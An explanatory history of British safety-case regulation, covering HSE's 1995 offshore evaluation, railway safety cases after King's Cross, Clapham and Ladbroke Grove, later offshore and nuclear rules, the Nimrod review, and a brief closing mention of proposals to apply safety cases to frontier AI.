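HSE planned to evaluate the Regulations once they had been fully in force for about two years. The Health and Safety Commission did not want to wait, so HSE published an interim evaluation in 1995. HSE staff analysed the safety cases and their own assessment records, while researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed managers and workers and studied costs. The researchers chose the companies themselves and did not tell HSE which ones they had chosen.

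They interviewed managers at 16 companies that operated oil and gas installations, five that owned drilling rigs, and four contractors. Most managers supported the safety case and thought it had improved how the industry managed safety. But only nine of the 21 operators and rig owners said that the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named Cullen's report as the main influence, and one manager called the Regulations a "happy coincidence".

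The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 workers who were about to fly offshore or were on their way. About 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks, and fewer than 1% said it made them less confident. These answers are good evidence of morale but do not show whether accidents had become less frequent.

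By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 of the safety cases for existing installations, although it had planned to finish assessing 118 by then. It had raised 588 formal concerns, 13 at Level 1 and 575 at Level 2, and companies had resolved 545. In a limited sample, about 45% of the notes dealt with engineering, 40% with hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% with management systems.

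In that sample, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and 45% led it to supply more information. Some of the improvements were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the routes to a rig's lifeboats from heat. The owner of one rig had neither shown that its risks were tolerable nor committed to upgrading it, so the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

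HSE argued that the 10% figure understated the effect of its assessments, because companies that knew HSE would examine their work made improvements before submitting it. This is plausible and consistent with the large sums companies spent on their installations, but HSE could not measure this effect.

The researchers estimated that the industry would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying with the Regulations by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. Companies found it hard to separate these costs from their other safety spending after Piper Alpha, and many left out senior managers' time, which might have added about £100 million to the industry's total safety bill. They could identify less than £20 million in financial benefits so far. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, mostly from better management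 and fewer accidents.

### The predicted fall in deaths

HSE also used figures from 13 safety cases to estimate how far the planned improvements would reduce the risk of death. Each case gave the individual risk, meaning one person's chance of being killed in a year, before and after the improvements. HSE multiplied this risk by twice the number of people on board, to include the workers who were onshore between shifts.

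Installation 9, a steel platform from 1978, had 155 people on board and an initial individual risk of 0.0039, or about 1 in 256. That gives 1.21 expected deaths a year (2 × 155 × 0.0039). The planned work would reduce the individual risk to 0.00083 and the expected deaths to 0.26. The table repeats this calculation for some other installations, with HSE's own totals.

| Installation | Start-up | People on board | Expected deaths a year before | Expected deaths a year after |
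|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: concrete platform | 1970 | 183 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 4: steel platform | 1993 | 146 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7: normally unmanned | 1990 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 9: steel platform | 1978 | 155 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| 13: steel platform | 1978 | 214 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| All 13 installations | | 1,127 | 4 | 1.19 |

The total falls by about 70%. The individual figures add up to 3.96 and 1.12, slightly less than HSE's totals, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Installations 2, 9 and 13 account for 82% of the reduction. Installation 7 had the highest individual risk, about 1 in 190, and its safety case predicted no improvement, but so few people worked there that it hardly affects the total.

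The absolute numbers are probably too high. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce, so 4 deaths a year among them would mean about 50 across the industry, or a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Only one disaster on that scale had occurred in British waters since the 1960s. The sample may have been unusually dangerous, or the companies may have made pessimistic assumptions. HSE may also have inflated the result by doubling the workforce, because its report defines individual risk as the risk to someone who is continuously exposed. The percentage reduction would be the same without the doubling.

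Even the 70% figure is a prediction. Companies and their consultants calculated the risks, and for the lower figures they assumed that the planned work would be finished and would perform as expected. HSE used these 13 cases because they contained enough data, and did not test whether they represented the industry.

The figures also cannot be used to isolate the effect of the Regulations. Some of the oldest platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons, companies were still responding to Piper Alpha itself, and there was no comparable group of installations without safety cases. HSE acknowledged these problems and said that it could draw firmer conclusions only from later data. It planned a fuller evaluation for 1996, perhaps with a study of accident statistics.

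### Discretion and paperwork

Charles Woolfson, an academic who studied labour relations in the North Sea oil industry, criticised goal-setting regulation for giving companies too much discretion. Companies chose their own methods and often calculated the risks that they then judged acceptable. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, the regulations that supported the safety case set "broad, and largely unquantified" objectives.

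Many managers, by contrast, found the process of preparing safety cases and getting them accepted bureaucratic and inflexible. They feared that new regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response would bring back prescriptive rules. Drilling companies said the rules had been designed for production platforms, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for rigs of the same design.

Companies in the cost survey reported spending £971 million from 1992 to 1995. They spent £135 million of this, or about 14%, on preparing safety cases and about 80% on physical improvements, including £202 million on temporary refuges. The figures omit management time, which would raise the share for safety cases somewhat, but physical improvements would clearly still account for most of the spending.

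HSE responded to the managers by discussing concerns before issuing formal notes, meeting senior managers regularly and working with the industry on clearer guidance. On discretion, Barrell stressed that the burden of proof stayed with the company. Wilkinson's argument that the operator knows its own plant best also applies here.

Wilkinson's point is a good reason to make the operator do the analysis, but it also means that outsiders will struggle to challenge the result. The withdrawn rig shows that HSE could reject a weak argument. Workers were less able to check safety cases themselves. More than 90% of those surveyed identified the correct definition of a safety case, yet over a fifth thought that HSE was responsible for producing safety cases. Among their safety representatives, 19% did not know that managers were legally required to consult them while preparing one.

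## Safety cases on the railways and later revisions, 1994 to 2026

Ministers extended safety cases to the railways while HSE was still assessing the first offshore ones. Two disasters in the late 1980s had discredited the way London Underground and British Rail managed safety, but the more immediate reason was the break-up of British Rail.

### King's Cross, Clapham Junction and privatisation

On 18 November 1987 a lit match fell onto a wooden escalator at King's Cross station on the London Underground and started a fire that killed 31 people and injured 100. Fires were common on the Underground, and staff dealt with them without calling the fire brigade. Managers had never installed fire or smoke detection, and assumed that passengers would have time to leave. Desmond Fennell, who led the public inquiry, thought managers were "fundamentally in error" to regard fires as inevitable on such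 an old system (quoted in Human Factors 101's online account, *King's Cross Fire*).

Fennell also criticised the Railway Inspectorate, which was supposed to oversee the Underground. According to *King's Cross 30 years on* (Prosser, 2017), the inspectorate spent less than one full-time inspector's work a year on the network, and Fennell called its relationship with London Underground "too-cosy". London Underground replaced its wooden escalators and built a safety management system. Prosser, who was chief inspector of railways at the time of writing, credits that approach with saving lives across Britain's railways.

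On 12 December 1988 a train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in south London, killing 35 people. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the collision to a loose wire. A technician working on new signalling had not cut back an old wire, which touched its former terminal and stopped a signal from turning red while a train stood on the line ahead. He had taken one day off in 13 weeks, and nobody carried out the wire count that would have revealed his mistake. As with the permits on Piper Alpha, the railway had a suitable check but no reliable way to tell whether staff were doing it.

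*Belt, braces and proactive safety*, an article in the trade magazine Operations Engineer, credits the two inquiries with moving the railways from reacting to accidents to preventing them. But a single company can run a safety management system without submitting a safety case to anyone. British Rail had controlled the track, the signals and the trains. In April 1994 a new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals, and the government began preparing to hand passenger services to private operators. Faulty brakes on one company's train could now kill another company's passengers, and every driver would depend on signals that another company maintained. The Health and Safety Commission proposed safety cases to make the companies' arrangements fit together.

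### Railtrack as judge of the train operators

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February, a month before Railtrack took over. Railtrack had to write a safety case for its track and signals, and HSE had to accept it. Each train operator then had to write its own safety case, which Railtrack had to accept at least 28 days before the trains started running. Railtrack also accepted safety cases for stations it owned, provided it controlled all the track serving them. HSE dealt with those for other stations after considering Railtrack's views.

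HSE judged Railtrack's safety case by the same test as an offshore one. To accept an operator's safety case, Railtrack only had to be satisfied that the operator's procedures, together with those in the other safety cases Railtrack had written or accepted, would allow it to meet its own legal duties. For example, Railtrack had to examine how an operator trained drivers to respond to signals, because a driver who passed a red signal could hit another company's train, but it could largely ignore how the operator protected mechanics in its workshops.

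Railtrack had to keep a record of its scrutiny of train operators' safety cases and send HSE a copy of each one it accepted. HSE did not decide whether they were good enough. An operator could appeal to the Secretary of State if Railtrack rejected its safety case or took unreasonably long to decide.

There were sensible reasons to give Railtrack this job. It knew the network and dealt with every operator, so it was well placed to notice when two companies' emergency plans conflicted. But it earned much of its income from the companies whose safety cases it judged. The train operators had no corresponding power over Railtrack's safety case, although their drivers relied on its signals.

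### Ladbroke Grove and the 2000 regulations

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service leaving London Paddington passed a red signal and collided with a First Great Western train at Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people. Drivers had already passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years. The government again asked Lord Cullen to hold an inquiry.

Cullen attributed the driver's error to management failures, according to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, an article by Thompsons Solicitors, a law firm that acts for trade unions. He wrote that several drivers passing the same signal at red "is a clear example of what is effectively an unsafe condition", and that a company that does not solve the problem has accepted that condition. Railtrack and Thames Trains both needed an accepted safety case to operate, but this requirement had not led anyone to make the signal safe.

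Ministers changed the arrangement before Cullen reported. According to Hansard (2002), the Health and Safety Commission recommended in 2000 that HSE, rather than Railtrack, should accept operators' safety cases. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* (2000) made the change from 31 December that year. HSE then decided on every train and station operator's safety case by the same test as Railtrack's. Railtrack still scrutinised the operators' cases, but could only recommend that HSE accept or reject them. If Railtrack was slow to make a recommendation, HSE could give it notice and decide without one.

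The 2000 Regulations also gave Railtrack new duties wherever other companies ran passenger trains on its track or operated stations that it served. It had to:

- obtain an independent assessment of its own safety case and of each operator's
- commission an independent audit at least once a year
- make sure operators followed their safety cases, and report certain failures to HSE.

HSE could order a company to revise its safety case, but had to give reasons and allow at least 28 days. Companies also had to let the public inspect their safety cases, so an outsider who suspected that a company had ignored a dangerous signal could now read what it had promised to do about such problems.

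The first part of Cullen's report led to a further amendment. In 2001 the Commission recommended that safety cases cover both organised evacuation and passengers escaping from a train on their own. Cullen had seen why this distinction mattered in his inquiry into Piper Alpha, where men died while waiting for someone to organise an evacuation.

Cullen published the second part on 20 September 2001. The government immediately accepted all 74 of its recommendations, as Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reported. Railtrack went into administration about two weeks later, and Network Rail took over the track and signals in 2002.

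### Why certificates replaced railway safety cases

The railways gave up safety cases in 2006 because of European law. A 2004 directive set up a common system of railway safety regulation, partly to make it easier to run trains across borders. Under this system, a train operator needed a safety certificate and the company in charge of the track needed a safety authorisation. Each document showed that the national regulator had accepted the company's safety management system.

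Ministers chose to replace several sets of regulations with one rather than add these documents to the existing rules. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives European harmonisation and simpler law as the reasons for the change. The department did not argue that safety cases had failed. Responsibility for railway safety moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation at the same time.

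Network Rail objected to losing the rule that train operators had to comply with its safety case. The department replied that the directive treated the companies as equals who had to co-operate, so it could not keep a rule that put one above the others.

| Period | What a train operator submitted | Who approved it | Role of the company controlling the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2000 | Safety case | Railtrack | Accepted or rejected it |
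| 2001 to 2006 | Safety case | HSE | Recommended a decision to HSE |
| From 2006 | Application for a safety certificate | Office of Rail Regulation | Co-operated as an equal |

Heritage railways, which mostly run old trains for enthusiasts and tourists, objected to another part of the 2006 reforms. Inspectors had previously approved their new equipment and works. The reforms instead required a railway that introduced something with a significant new risk to have a competent person verify its safety. Larger heritage railways could use their own staff or volunteers, but smaller ones might have to pay outside experts. Goal-setting regulation is based on the assumption that operators know their own equipment best, but a small railway run by volunteers may not have engineers with that knowledge. Ministers allowed heritage railways and tramways to keep using the old approval system until 2008.

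Written submissions to the regulator continued after the change of name. Network Rail's *Safety Authorisation for Mainline Infrastructure and Managed Stations Operation* (2022), for example, updates the company's application to keep running the main line and the stations it manages. The submission now centres on the company's management system, which had been only one part of a safety case.

### The offshore rules from 2005 to 2026

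Offshore operators still needed safety cases. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2005), in force from 6 April 2006, removed some of the paperwork that companies had complained about in the 1990s. The operator of a new platform now sent HSE a shorter design notification instead of a full safety case for the design, early enough to take account of any concerns HSE raised within three months. Companies also sent a notification instead of a safety case when two installations were going to work together.

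HSE still had to accept a safety case before an installation could operate. After that, the company had to review it thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if HSE told it to. HSE could also order revisions. If the revisions did not satisfy HSE, it could suspend the safety case, and the installation then had to stop operating. The suspension stayed in force during any appeal to the Secretary of State.

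The 2005 Regulations also dealt with the problem of ignored audits, which Marjorie Mowlam had raised in the Commons after Piper Alpha. For each audit, the company had to record the main findings, the recommendations, what it planned to do about them and by when. It then had to record what it had done. A company could still ignore a recommendation, but an inspector could now find this out more easily.

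In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico and caused an enormous oil spill. The European Union responded with a directive on offshore safety in 2013, and Britain implemented it through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015).

The 2015 Regulations brought environmental damage into the safety case. The definition of a major accident now included a major environmental incident caused by, for example, a fire or a loss of control over a well. It also covered fires and explosions that could easily have killed someone but did not. Companies had to judge this as if a normally unattended installation had people on board. The new definition no longer listed helicopter collisions separately.

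A company also had to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, covering its installations outside the European Union as well as those in British waters. Independent experts had to examine the equipment that safety and environmental protection depended on, and others had to examine the design and condition of wells. HSE and the Secretary of State now judged safety cases jointly, as the "competent authority".

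The 2015 Regulations remain the main offshore law in 2026, although the 2005 Regulations still apply in some inland waters, such as estuaries. On 6 April 2026, the date announced in HSE's *Public consultation response*, ministers extended the 2015 Regulations to offshore installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen. According to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*, companies in these new industries must have safety cases and emergency arrangements. HSE alone assesses their safety cases.

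Nuclear operators still write safety cases under their site licences, and the most hazardous onshore chemical sites still write safety reports, now under 2015 regulations. Main-line railways use certificates and authorisations instead.

### The Nimrod aircraft and the paperwork criticism

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009, he concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and that this danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

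The Nimrod already had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and it missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. He thought the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They used the safety case to document this belief, when they should have used it to check whether the aircraft was safe.

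Haddon-Cave still thought the method was worth keeping. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them what to look for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and wanted the people who operated the equipment to do more of the work.

The Ministry of Defence both owned the Nimrod and had to be satisfied with its safety case, whereas offshore operators have to convince a separate regulator. Defenders of the civil regimes can also point to this real difference. But an outside regulator mostly sees the hazards that a company has chosen to describe, and would not necessarily have noticed one that the manufacturer, the ministry and an independent adviser had all missed.

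Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems, made a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so an engineer who has to argue that a system is safe may overlook or explain away evidence of danger. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also argued that there was little good evidence that safety cases worked better than other kinds of regulation.

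One reply is that a good safety case already includes the search she wanted, because Cullen's formal safety assessment starts with hazards. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety arguments, went further in their method *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask authors to search for "defeaters", meaning reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record their response to each.

This would help if authors took it seriously, but people who want approval would still be looking for reasons to doubt their own work. A sceptical assessor, like the inspectors who rejected the Trawsfynydd safety case, is therefore important. Leveson's point about evidence is harder to answer, and HSE's 1995 evaluation did not settle it.

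The criticism also spread to the offshore industry, for which Cullen had designed the safety case. In 2018, thirty years after Piper Alpha, Thompson and Taylor asked in the title of a paper whether safety cases were past their sell-by date. Supporters of the offshore regime can reply that the 2005 Regulations had already replaced some safety cases with shorter notifications, and that companies in the 1990s spent far more on physical improvements than on writing the documents. However, those spending figures come from the first few years, when old platforms needed a lot of work, so they are little evidence of the value of a fifth revision for a platform that has barely changed.

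In the nuclear industry, recent criticism has focused on cost and delay. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too complex and too cautious. It wanted regulators' decisions to be more proportionate to the risk. ALARP is already supposed to ensure this, but an operator that expects a long argument with the regulator may find it cheaper to add an excessive precaution or more pages of analysis than to defend leaving them out.

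### Borrowing by AI researchers

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI systems, taking the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They suggested that a developer should state what it considers safe enough, define the circumstances in which it will use the system, and set out its argument and evidence. Companies could do this voluntarily, or governments could require it.

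In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers lost too much of the original safety case method when they borrowed it, and that they should learn more from the established practice of safety engineers.
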